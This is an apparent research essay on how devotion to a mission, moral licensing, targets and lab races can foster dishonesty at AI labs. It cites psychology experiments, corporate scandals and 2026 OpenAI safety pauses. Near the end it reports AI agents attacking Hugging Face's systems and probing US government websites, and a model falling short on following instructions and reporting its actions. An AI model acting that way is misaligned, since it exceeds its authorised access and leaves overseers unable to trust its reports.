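### The case for consistency

Older research predicts that good deeds lead to more good deeds. In self-perception theory, people learn what they are like by watching what they do, so someone who helps a stranger concludes that they are helpful and acts accordingly. Cognitive dissonance theory adds that people find it uncomfortable to act against their own values. Psychologists call this pattern moral consistency.

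The best evidence comes from "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In one, people who had helped to promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Ferguson and colleagues put the average effect in such studies at 0.44, considerably larger than their estimate for licensing. But these experiments measure whether people agree to help another good cause, and people who do so could still be dishonest about their work for the first.

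The two theories can make opposite predictions about the same people at an AI lab. According to Vendrov, Anthropic's co-founders all pledged most of their equity to charity. Consistency predicts that the pledge would lead them to hold themselves to a higher standard elsewhere, while licensing predicts that they would feel entitled to some slack. Researchers have suggested that good deeds produce consistency when they require a large sacrifice and licensing when they require little. If so, a large pledge would tend to produce consistency, and a public statement of concern about AI risk would be more worrying because it requires almost no sacrifice. However, Donnelly and colleagues say that the conditions that determine which effect occurs are not well understood.

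People's reasons for doing good may also matter. *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?* reports two field studies and an experiment in which people who found their work meaningful were more helpful and generous if their organization was socially responsible, while people who didn't were less helpful and generous if it was. Chicago Booth describes research by Yam, Klotz, He and Reynolds, which found that employees who helped colleagues because of company pressure felt entitled to misbehave afterward.

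If these findings hold up, an engineer who joined for the salary and was then made to spend a month on safety paperwork may be more likely to feel owed something than a committed safety researcher. This would count against the idea that hiring devoted people adds to the risk, at least as far as licensing is concerned.

### Praise inside an AI lab

Licensing looks strongest in studies where participants were observed, and the situation of people who work on AI safety only partly matches those studies. They often get public credit for good motives, but in the experiments someone typically saw both the good deed and the later, worse one. Rotella and colleagues got the same pattern when they excluded studies in which visibility changed between the two. When an employee hides a failed test, others see their good intentions but not what they are doing now. The evidence therefore applies better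 to lapses that people commit openly and expect others to forgive, such as weakening a rule with a thin explanation, than to secret fraud.

Another problem is that the acts studied were small. Participants gave a few dollars less or expressed a slightly biased opinion, usually within an hour of the good deed. Even a modest shift could matter if it applied to serious decisions. Suppose that 10% of ordinary employees would slant a safety report under pressure. If licensing raised everyone's willingness by 0.51 standard deviations, about 22% would. But Rotella and colleagues don't expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity, and nobody has shown that the shift extends from small acts to serious deception or that it lasts for years.

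People's good deeds can also make others less likely to object when they do wrong. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research in which people condemned a hit-and-run driver less if they knew that the driver had helped the homeless, and employees tolerated more abuse from a boss who had previously behaved well. Directors, funders and reporters who admire a lab's founders may likewise ask fewer questions. This can happen even if the founders don't feel licensed by their own good deeds, and it resembles the misplaced trust that NGO staff described in the interviews on the halo effect.

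*Speaking up, acting out* (2026) argues that employees who speak up about ethics gain moral credits and then become more likely to behave unethically. The link was strongest among employees whose supervisors thanked them warmly and who felt less accountable for their actions. A lab should still thank people who raise concerns, but it can have someone else check their work as carefully as anyone's.

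Licensing is very hard to identify in a real case, because nearly every bad act at a safety organization will follow a good one. If a lab publishes a careful risk report in March and breaks a promise in April, the order of events is no evidence that the report licensed the breach. Investigators would need more specific evidence, such as a message in which someone argued that the lab had already done its share.

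## Does devotion to a cause or a group increase dishonesty?

When employees mislead a regulator to help their lab, organizational psychologists call it unethical pro-organizational behavior, a term for wrongdoing meant to benefit one's organization. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) predicted in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* that people would do this more if they identified strongly with their employer, meaning that they felt its successes and failures as their own.

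The two early field studies by Umphress and colleagues supported the narrower claim that strong identification with an organization goes with more wrongdoing among employees who also believe firmly in returning favors. The researchers suggest that these employees may expect their organization to reward them later, so self-interest may be part of the explanation.

### What loyal employees say they would do

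Researchers usually measure this behavior with a six-item questionnaire in which employees rate how far they agree with statements about what they would do. One statement, which appears in *The Contagion of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior*, is that they would withhold a refund from an overcharged customer if their organization needed them to. Another, from *Why does a leader's other-oriented perfectionism lead employees to do bad things?*, is that they would misrepresent the truth to make the organization look good. The questionnaire measures what people say they would do in an imagined situation, so loyal employees may agree with statements they would never act on, and people who have recently done these things may deny it.

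Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants. They estimated a correlation of 0.188 between identification and unethical pro-organizational behavior, with a 95% interval from 0.125 to 0.251. To see how large that is, suppose that both traits follow bell curves and vary together in the usual way. Among people who identify more than average with their employer, the share who are also more willing than average to do wrong for it is

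1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π = 1/2 + arcsin(0.188) ÷ π ≈ 0.56.

About 56% of the more loyal half would be above average in willingness to lie, compared with 44% of the less loyal half. That difference is real, but a manager who used loyalty to predict who would lie would do little better than chance.

Self-interest predicts unethical pro-organizational behavior better than concern for others or the organization does. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) compared the two explanations by examining which traits and attitudes correlate with the behavior. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.09 for measures of concern for others or the organization and 0.33 for measures of self-interest. By the same calculation as before, 0.33 would give a split of about 61% to 39%. Someone who distorts the truth for an AI lab may well be thinking about a promotion or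 the value of their shares.

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational and self-reported. As with the NGO halo scale, the causation could run the other way, or a demanding boss could produce both the loyalty and the lies. *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used data from 20,957 people and found that employees were more willing to do wrong for the organization when their leaders did so too.

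The results on ethical leaders are more surprising. Employees with such leaders were less inclined to excuse wrongdoing, which was associated with less wrongdoing, but they also had closer relationships with their leaders, which was associated with more. If these links are causal, a principled and well-liked founder could give staff fewer excuses for misleading the public but a stronger wish to protect the lab.

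The theory also overlaps with ethical fading. *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* proposes that loyalty leads people to overlook the moral content of what they are doing. The questionnaires can't test that very well, because each item describes the act so plainly that it draws attention to the moral content.

### Lying together

Experiments with dice avoid some of these problems because researchers know how often honest people would win. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) introduces a game in which two players each roll a die in private, so nobody can check their reports. The first player rolls and reports a number. The second player sees that report, then rolls and reports a number too. If the reported numbers match, each player earns that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earns anything.

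Honest pairs would report a double one time in six, or 16.7% of the time. The 20 pairs in the main experiment, who played 20 rounds each, reported doubles 81.5% of the time. People who rolled both dice alone reported doubles 55% of the time, so they also cheated a lot, but less than pairs. A replication in the United Kingdom gave similar results.

A variation in which the second player earned €1 whatever happened comes closer to testing whether people lie out of devotion. Only the first player could gain from a false double, but pairs still reported doubles about 42% of the time. Some people will evidently lie for a stranger when they gain nothing themselves, though far more will do so when they share the proceeds.

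Partners also seem to take cues from each other. In the main experiment, five first players reported a six in every round, and all their partners reported a double in every round. Among the other 15 pairs, only five second players did so. The numbers are small, but Weisel and Shalvi saw a similar pattern in the British repeat.

They probably overestimated the main effect. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the main condition in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and found a similar pattern but a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026). The effect may have been smaller because the original participants had a background in economics and the later ones in psychology.

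Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, gathered results from 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants. To compare different games, they scored each group on a scale where 0% means honesty and 100% means the most profitable lie possible. For a group that reports at least as much as honesty would give, the score is

(group's report − honest report) ÷ (maximum report − honest report).

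In the dice game, honest pairs would earn an average of €0.58 each per round, and the maximum is €6. Weisel and Shalvi's pairs earned €4.28 each per round, so they took (4.28 − 0.58) ÷ (6 − 0.58), or 68%, of the possible gain from lying. The average across all the conditions was 35.6%. People who play simpler dice games alone typically take about a quarter of the possible gain. Groups may therefore lie somewhat more than individuals, though the games differ too much for a precise comparison.

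Leib and colleagues also found that people lied more when their partners did, and that lying increased as a game went on. Groups lied less when their lies hurt a third party. That last finding may not apply to AI lab staff who believe that their lab's success protects the public, because they may not think a misleading safety report hurts anyone.

### When a charity gains

Most of these games involve a partner but no cause. Chua, Chang and Riambau (2022) added a charity in *Lying behavior when payoffs are shared with charity*. They asked 524 people in Singapore to roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers worth more money. The money went entirely to the participant, entirely to a charity the participant had chosen, or to both in a fixed proportion. The estimates of lying cover people who rolled a four or less, since they had the most to gain from a false report. After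 the payout, participants also said whether they had been honest.

| Share kept by participant | Share to charity | Estimated to have lied | Admitted lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 1 of 108 |
| 90% | 10% | 21% | 5 of 101 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6 of 110 |
| 10% | 90% | 29% | 8 of 103 |
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 3 of 102 |

People lied least when the charity got everything. A good cause on its own was a weak reason to lie, at least for students with a few dollars at stake. But participants who kept only a tenth of the money lied about as often as those who kept it all. Perhaps the charity's gain made up for their smaller share, or perhaps people care whether they gain anything, not how much. Weisel and Shalvi's British experiment fits the second explanation, since doubling the payments did not change how much people lied.

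The confessions are directly relevant to mission-driven rationalization. Only one person who kept all the money confessed, compared with 19 of the 314 who split it with a charity. Chua and colleagues think that sharing with a charity makes a lie easier to admit, perhaps because people can say they were helping a good cause. There were too few confessions to establish this, but the idea merits further research.

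In a 2026 experiment by Mokos and colleagues, 144 participants, mostly students in Hungary, played the second role in Weisel and Shalvi's game. They thought their partner was at another university, but it was a computer program that reported either fair rolls or suspiciously high ones. For half of the participants, a win sent 300 forints, less than a euro, to a charity they had picked, in addition to the money they won themselves.

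Without the charity, the typical participant reported three doubles in 20 rounds, about what honest players would report. With the charity, the typical participant reported four with an honest partner and five with a dishonest one. Only the charity groups reported clearly more doubles than honest players would. The partner's dishonesty made no clear difference, contrary to what Weisel and Shalvi found, although 20 rounds may have been too few for participants to notice that a partner was dishonest. Adding a charity had a statistically significant direct effect only among those with a dishonest partner, so this result also needs repeating.

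Many AI lab employees are in a similar position to Mokos and colleagues' charity groups, because a successful release raises the value of their shares and, as they see it, also helps humanity. The experiments suggest that personal gain combined with a cause tempts people more than the cause alone, but they involved trivial sums and strangers who met once. Nobody has run the same test on people who have given years to a cause.

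### How corruption becomes normal

A laboratory game lasts less than an hour, but an organization can keep up a dishonest practice for decades, long after the people who started it have left. The University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* describes Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand's 2003 model, which explains this persistence through three processes that reinforce one another: institutionalization, rationalization and socialization.

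Institutionalization turns a single act into a routine. A manager approves something improper to get through a crisis, it works, and the next team copies it because that is now how the job is done. Rationalization gives people reasons to believe it isn't wrong. Socialization passes the routine and the reasons to new employees. They usually start with a small favor or a minor omission, and they want their colleagues to accept them. By the time they understand what the practice is, they have taken part in it. Anand said that in most cases "the behavior creeps up on people".

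All three occurred with false training reports in the US Army. Impossible requirements made the reports routine, people excused them by citing the troops' welfare, and euphemisms gave newcomers a harmless-sounding way to talk about them.

*Business as usual*, a later paper that develops the model, says that employees may rationalize collectively to get rid of regret. A shared excuse is harder to challenge than a private one, because anyone who questions it is also accusing their colleagues. Criminologists have long called one such excuse an appeal to higher loyalties. The wrongdoer admits that the rule matters but says that friends, the company or a cause matter more. "We can't let a less careful lab win" could be a sound argument about strategy, but it would be an appeal to higher loyalties if someone used it to defend a misleading statement.

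The model is based on known cases of corruption, so we can't use it to estimate what share of organizations under the same pressures stay honest. Dishonesty also doesn't always develop gradually. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company where lying had been central to the business since its founding. Employees accepted lying as part of the work, and commercial success was enough to justify it without a larger mission.

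Strong attachment makes these processes harder to interrupt. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of research on identification, recounts the argument that people who come to depend on their organization for almost all their needs may suppress disagreement and support unethical behavior. An employee whose friends, income and sense of purpose all come from one lab has a lot to lose by objecting.

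### Police officers and aid workers

Police work offers clear examples of lying for a cause. When officers plant evidence or lie in court to convict someone they believe is guilty, it is usually called noble-cause corruption. In 1994 the Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police, reported that officers in some precincts falsified evidence so often that they had a word for it, "testilying".

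Such officers may sincerely want to protect the public, but when they lie because they are certain of a defendant's guilt, they remove the check that a trial is meant to provide. If the false testimony succeeds, the conviction seems to prove them right. Arrests can also bring overtime pay and promotion, so even here the noble cause is hard to separate from self-interest.

The interviews on the NGO halo effect suggest that misplaced trust may matter more in charities than lies told for a good cause. Oxfam's conduct in Haiti shows how the two can occur together.

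In 2011 Oxfam GB, the British arm of the aid charity, investigated sexual misconduct by staff in Haiti, including the use of prostitutes, during its response to the 2010 earthquake. It allowed its country director to resign. The details became widely known only in February 2018, when *The Times* reported them. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, published the findings of its own inquiry in June 2019 and gave Oxfam GB an official warning. It found that the charity's culture had tolerated poor behavior and that in 2011 Oxfam GB had not been as full and frank about the misconduct as it should have been. Oxfam GB accepted the findings and apologized.

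Mission-driven rationalization could explain Oxfam's incomplete disclosure of the abuse, but not the abuse itself, because nobody exploits women in a disaster zone to further a charity's mission. A manager at an aid charity can reason that a scandal will reduce donations and that people will die as a result. But companies also play down scandals to protect their reputation, and the Commission's findings don't establish that Oxfam's managers reasoned this way. The case more clearly shows that a charity's good reputation can delay outside scrutiny for years.

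### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, a small American nonprofit that Geoff Anders founded in 2011, was much closer to the AI safety community. It organized early effective altruism conferences, and many of its members lived and worked together in the San Francisco Bay Area. They studied psychology, partly by working on one another's minds, hoping to greatly improve the world. The original group broke up in 2019, and a smaller organization continued under the same name.

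In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an essay about her time at Leverage from 2017 to 2019. She wrote that the group believed it was exceptionally important to the world's future, and that the psychological work and the pressure around it had done her serious and lasting harm. Anders replied that month in a public letter that expressed sympathy and promised an inquiry. Another former member, writing as Cathleen, defended the project in *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*. Leverage published the results of its inquiry in 2022, reporting that a small number of members had had very negative experiences, while others had valued their time there.

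An organization can't settle a dispute like this by investigating itself, though publishing unfavorable findings adds some credibility. The accounts mainly describe psychological harm and power, so they are weak evidence that devotion makes people dishonest. They are better evidence about socialization. If the same few people are someone's colleagues, housemates and informal therapists, that person has almost nobody outside the group to discuss doubts with.

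### Moral identity as a restraint

People can also be devoted to honesty. Psychologists use "moral identity" to mean how central being a good person is to someone's sense of self. A common questionnaire lists nine traits, including "honest", "caring" and "fair", and asks people how much they agree with statements about them, such as that having these traits would make them feel good. Luan and colleagues found that people with a stronger moral identity and people who took more responsibility were less willing to do wrong for their organization.

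This is evidence against the idea that moral commitment is dangerous in itself. It has the same weakness as the evidence on loyalty, because someone who wants to look good on one questionnaire will probably want to look good on the other.

The dice game results are more mixed. In one analysis of all participants, Mokos and colleagues found that people who cared more about fairness and about avoiding harm reported fewer doubles. But concern for fairness was associated with more doubles in the group that had both a charity and a dishonest partner. Loyalty to one's own group was associated with more doubles when the partner was dishonest and there was no charity. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and none of the simple correlations remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

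The nine traits can also conflict. A safety researcher who sees themselves as caring might mislead a regulator to protect the public, whereas one who sees themselves as honest would find that much harder. A lab that hires for commitment to the mission selects for concern about the outcome and would have to look for honesty separately.

### Does a mission raise the rate?

No study appears to have tested the strong claim by comparing confirmed misconduct at organizations with a world-saving mission and at similar organizations without one. The NGO interviews had no comparison group. The 2007 employee survey found nearly the same results for nonprofits and businesses, but most nonprofits don't have a world-saving mission.

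Hospitals allow a closer comparison, because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals do the same work and bill the same public insurer. Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, found that for-profit hospitals in the United States shifted more of their pneumonia patients into the best-paid billing category than nonprofit hospitals did. Some of that coding may have been legitimate, and community hospitals differ greatly from frontier AI labs. The result still counts against the idea that a charitable purpose generally makes people less honest.

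Famous cases can't show whether devotion to a mission increases dishonesty. John Bingham, who co-wrote the 2010 study of unethical pro-organizational behavior, told BYU that Enron was a "high-mission, strong-values organization". But Enron's executives also stood to make fortunes from its share price, so we can't tell from its collapse how much the mission contributed. A better test would compare random audits of nonprofits and companies that hold the same kind of government contract, after surveying their staff about how much the mission matters to them.

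## What do targets, deadlines and races do to honesty?

Goal pressure, meaning pressure to meet a hard target or deadline, can lead employees to cheat even when they aren't motivated by loyalty or a mission. AI labs have launch dates and fast-moving rivals, so goal pressure could explain some of the conduct that critics attribute to zeal.

### Just short of the goal

The best-known experiment on goals and dishonesty appears in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004). Students made words from jumbled letters in several timed rounds, then marked their own work and reported how many valid words they had found. The researchers told one group to do their best, gave a second group a specific target for each round, and gave a third group the same kind of target plus money for reaching it. Afterward they compared the reports with the students' actual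 answers.

Students who had missed a target were more likely to overstate their results than students who had only been trying to do their best. This was true whether or not money was at stake, so students seem to have valued reaching the target for its own sake. The effect was particularly strong among those who had fallen just short.

A simple model explains why near misses are so tempting. Suppose that reaching a target *g* is worth *b* to someone, in cash or in pride, and that lying has a cost *c* that grows with the size of the lie. Someone who really scored *x* will lie if

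b > c(g − x).

A student who is one word short of the target can gain all of *b* by inventing one word, while a student who is five words short has to invent five to gain the same amount. A student with no target gains only a little from each invented word. Students still cheated without a target in the slippery-slope experiments by Welsh and colleagues, where they earned a flat rate per correct answer.

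Company accounts show a similar pattern. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that American companies reported fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss adjusted their figures to show a profit. Many of those adjustments were probably legal. Later researchers have argued that the unusual distribution of reported earnings comes partly from how the study scaled earnings and chose its sample.

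An AI lab with a numerical safety threshold should look most closely at results that only just pass. If a model needs to refuse 95% of dangerous requests and refuses 94%, someone will think of a plausible reason to rerun the test or drop a badly worded question. The reason may even be correct, but nobody would have looked for it if the score had been 96%.

### Did goals go wild?

In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Galinsky and Bazerman argued that managers set goals too freely and should treat them like a strong drug with a warning label. They blamed goals for encouraging cheating and excessive risks, narrowing people's attention, hindering learning and damaging cooperation. One of their examples was Sears, which in the early 1990s set its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour. Staff responded by overcharging customers and selling them unnecessary repairs. Another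 was the Ford Pinto, which Ford wanted on sale quickly, weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. Those targets did not cover the risk of the fuel tank catching fire in a crash.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and misdescribing earlier research. Decades of experiments had found that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when urged to do their best, and goal-setting researchers had already written about the pitfalls. Locke and Latham thought the remedy for a badly chosen goal was to choose a better one.

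Locke and Latham were right about the anecdotes, since the Sears and Ford cases can't show how often a sales target leads to fraud. Famous scandals can't show how often missions do, for the same reason. But evidence that goals raise output doesn't show whether they also raise cheating, particularly if the studies never checked for it. Some of the extra output may come from cheating that nobody caught.

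Later evidence mostly favors the critics on dishonesty specifically. *What Causes Unethical Behavior?* (Belle and Cantarelli, 2017), a meta-analysis of 137 experiments, found that challenging performance goals and time pressure increased unethical behavior, while monitoring reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a single experiment with students, but it draws on a field in which several famous findings have since failed to replicate.

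Goals may also affect people differently. Niven and Healy (2016), in *Susceptibility to the 'Dark Side' of Goal-Setting*, tested working adults and reported that specific goals were more of a problem for people who tend to justify bad conduct on moral grounds. If that holds up, it is risky for a lab to combine hard deadlines with a ready-made moral justification. However, this was a single experiment, and its participants had no shared mission.

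### People in a hurry

Deadlines can also make people overlook something they care about. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those due right away and 10% of those already late. Half the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether they helped. The groups were very small and the study measured helping, not honesty, but it illustrates how working on a noble subject may do little to stop people in a hurry from neglecting it in practice.

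The findings on whether time pressure increases lying are less consistent. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) reported in *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* that people lied more about a die roll when they had to answer quickly. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) didn't find the effect in two preregistered replications. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), a meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues, may reconcile these results. It found that pushing people to act on intuition, for example by rushing them, increased lying when the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, but not when it was a particular person. Readers misled by an AI safety report would usually be abstract victims too.

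### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted each household to hold eight of its products, under the slogan "eight is great", and set sales quotas for branches and individual employees. To meet these quotas, employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Some moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active, or invented email addresses to enroll people in online banking.

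In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years. Its review had identified about 2.1 million deposit and credit card accounts that customers might not have authorized, and in 2017 a review of a longer period raised the figure to as many as 3.5 million. Both figures include some accounts that customers had approved but never used. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It admitted that unrealistic sales goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products without consent or under false pretenses.

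Wells Fargo caught and dismissed about a thousand employees a year but kept the quotas. Each dismissal seemed to deal with one dishonest employee, an impression close to the error about causation that Tenbrunsel and Messick described. The bank's independent directors concluded in their 2017 report that legal, personnel and audit staff had tended to handle cases one at a time and had missed the pattern, partly because the bank let each division run itself.

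Internal complaints at Wells Fargo didn't stop the misconduct either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, admitted in 2017 that its examiners had known by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives. When the examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the community banking division, why there were so many, she said the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, and they didn't pursue the matter far enough. Tolstedt's lawyers rejected the directors' later attempt to blame her, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

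Some Wells Fargo employees also said the bank fired them for calling its ethics hotline. In one 2017 case, the Labor Department ordered the bank to rehire a manager who had reported suspected fraud and to pay about $5.4 million. The bank disagreed with the findings and asked for a hearing. Whatever the merits of that case, a few such stories would have been enough to persuade employees to keep quiet when they had quotas to meet and had just seen a colleague dismissed.

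The Wells Fargo case supports the weaker claim that mission-driven organizations need the same controls as everyone else. An ordinary bank produced millions of suspicious accounts when only its share price and its employees' jobs were at stake. If a lab produces many misleading test results, investigators should examine the launch schedule before they examine the mission.

### How a race differs from a quota

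Employees can see who set a quota and argue that it is too high. In a race between labs, rivals set the target and keep moving it, so a lab's own managers can't lower it. Labs often have to guess how far along their rivals are, and a lab that reaches the standard it was aiming for may find that a competitor has already passed it.

Competition can corrupt standards even in organizations that don't claim to be saving the world. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. An inspector has little to gain by failing a car if he knows a nearby competitor will pass it.

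That inspector may say, "They'll only go across the road." People at AI labs have a more powerful version of this argument, which is that if they slow down, someone less careful will build the technology first. A Wells Fargo banker could hardly tell herself that a fake account made the customer safer, but a lab employee can believe that an earlier launch makes everyone safer. Moving fast then feels like a duty, and asking for another two weeks of testing can look selfish or naive.

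### When is the race argument sound?

The argument isn't just an excuse, and under some conditions it is correct. Suppose a careful lab and a less careful rival are racing to build a dangerous system, and only the winner's system matters. The careful lab has a probability *p* of winning. The chance of catastrophe is *a* if it wins and *b* if the rival wins, so the total risk is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Speeding up raises *p* by Δp, but it also raises the lab's own risk by Δa because there is less time for testing. If the rival responds by hurrying too, its risk rises by Δb. Speeding up reduces the total risk only if

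Δp(b − a − Δa) > pΔa + (1 − p − Δp)Δb.

The left side is the benefit of keeping a more dangerous rival from winning, and the right side is the harm from haste at both labs. Some invented numbers show how easily the answer changes.

| Situation | Careful lab's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before speeding up | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10.0% |
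| The lab speeds up and the rival doesn't react | 60% | 6% | 15% | 9.6% |
| The rival speeds up by as much | 50% | 6% | 16% | 11.0% |
| Before speeding up, with a rival only slightly worse | 50% | 5% | 8% | 6.5% |
| The lab speeds up and this rival doesn't react | 60% | 6% | 8% | 6.8% |

The lead has to change the outcome. If arriving first gives a lab no influence over how others build or use the technology, the left side is zero and haste only adds risk. The rival must also speed up by less than the lab does, which is unlikely when both watch each other's launches and each has staff making the same argument about the other. The last two rows show that even if the rival doesn't react at all, speeding up backfires when the rival is only a little more dangerous.

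Motivated reasoning can distort a lab's estimates of how careless its rivals are, how much its lead matters and how they will respond, because the lab would like every answer to favor staying in the race. Its staff know their own safety work in detail but see their rivals' work mostly from outside, so they can sincerely overestimate how much more careful they are, and two labs may each be certain that the other is the reckless one.

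In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analyzed a more formal model in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more hostility between them could increase the danger. Better information about one another's capabilities could also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. That result assumes a winner-take-all race, and information about rivals' safety measures could have the opposite effect.

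Work that was justified by a race can also continue after that justification no longer holds. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that most colleagues who stayed gave scientific curiosity as their reason. Others had a new reason, which may have been a good one. They thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan.

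The same reasoning now appears in national policy. After OpenAI paused some of its training in September 2026, President Donald Trump refused to slow American AI development, saying the country was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A large lead is also the best argument that a country can pause without falling behind. If a country must hurry whether it is behind or far ahead, its position in the race doesn't determine whether it should hurry. Anthropic also relied on a form of the race argument when it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

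Even a sound race argument justifies only moving faster. It might justify testing a model for 20 days instead of 30, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the tests lasted 30. Deceiving people about a safety test also stops regulators and rivals from judging how careful the lab is, and the race argument depends on the lab being careful.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its policy on dangerous capabilities. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, an average of at least one every three and a half months. He explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs, according to The Express Tribune's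 *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which cites TechCrunch's report, he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the example of a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, earlier in 2026.

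Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He did not accuse them of bad faith or complain that the safety reports were false. His account is therefore better evidence of goal pressure than of misconduct, and it fits the seminary experiment rather well, since both involve decent people in a hurry.

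According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, Robinson said that staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. This suggests how sprinting can perpetuate itself. People who are always preparing the next launch can fix what went wrong with the last one, but they can't easily ask whether launches should come so often.

Robinson wanted labs to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human error can't cause a disaster, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that he knew of no colleague with practical experience of keeping planes or reactors safe. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because aviation too learned by trial and error, becoming safe partly by investigating crashes, and engineers understand how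 a reactor fails much better than anyone understands how an advanced AI model does. Robinson seems to accept the second point, since he also called for new science to keep such systems under control.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because they expected an accident at any plant to threaten them all. By contrast, an AI lab that thinks in terms of a race sees a rival's weak safety as a reason to go faster.

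### Would a company that only sprints have paused?

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps its models within what it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Its record in 2026 provides some support for this.

- In July OpenAI halted some of its work after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.
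- On August 7 it slowed work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had slowed one of its own models for that reason before.
- On September 25 it paused training again, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon reports that it promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.
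- On September 28 news came that it had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done, as IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports.

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. A company that followed the race argument without limit would not have accepted these costs and delays while its rivals kept working.

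Yet the July and September pauses came after something had gone wrong, which fits Robinson's claim that OpenAI waits for a failure and then improves the safeguards. The August slowdown and the canceled release are better evidence against him, because both times OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model. The August decision also followed a rule that OpenAI had written well before it knew which launch the rule would delay.

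It is harder to tell how much care the August slowdown allowed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days later, and confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. OpenAI said it had greatly strengthened the protections. Four weeks might have been plenty or far too little, depending on how much of the work was already under way, which the dates alone don't show.

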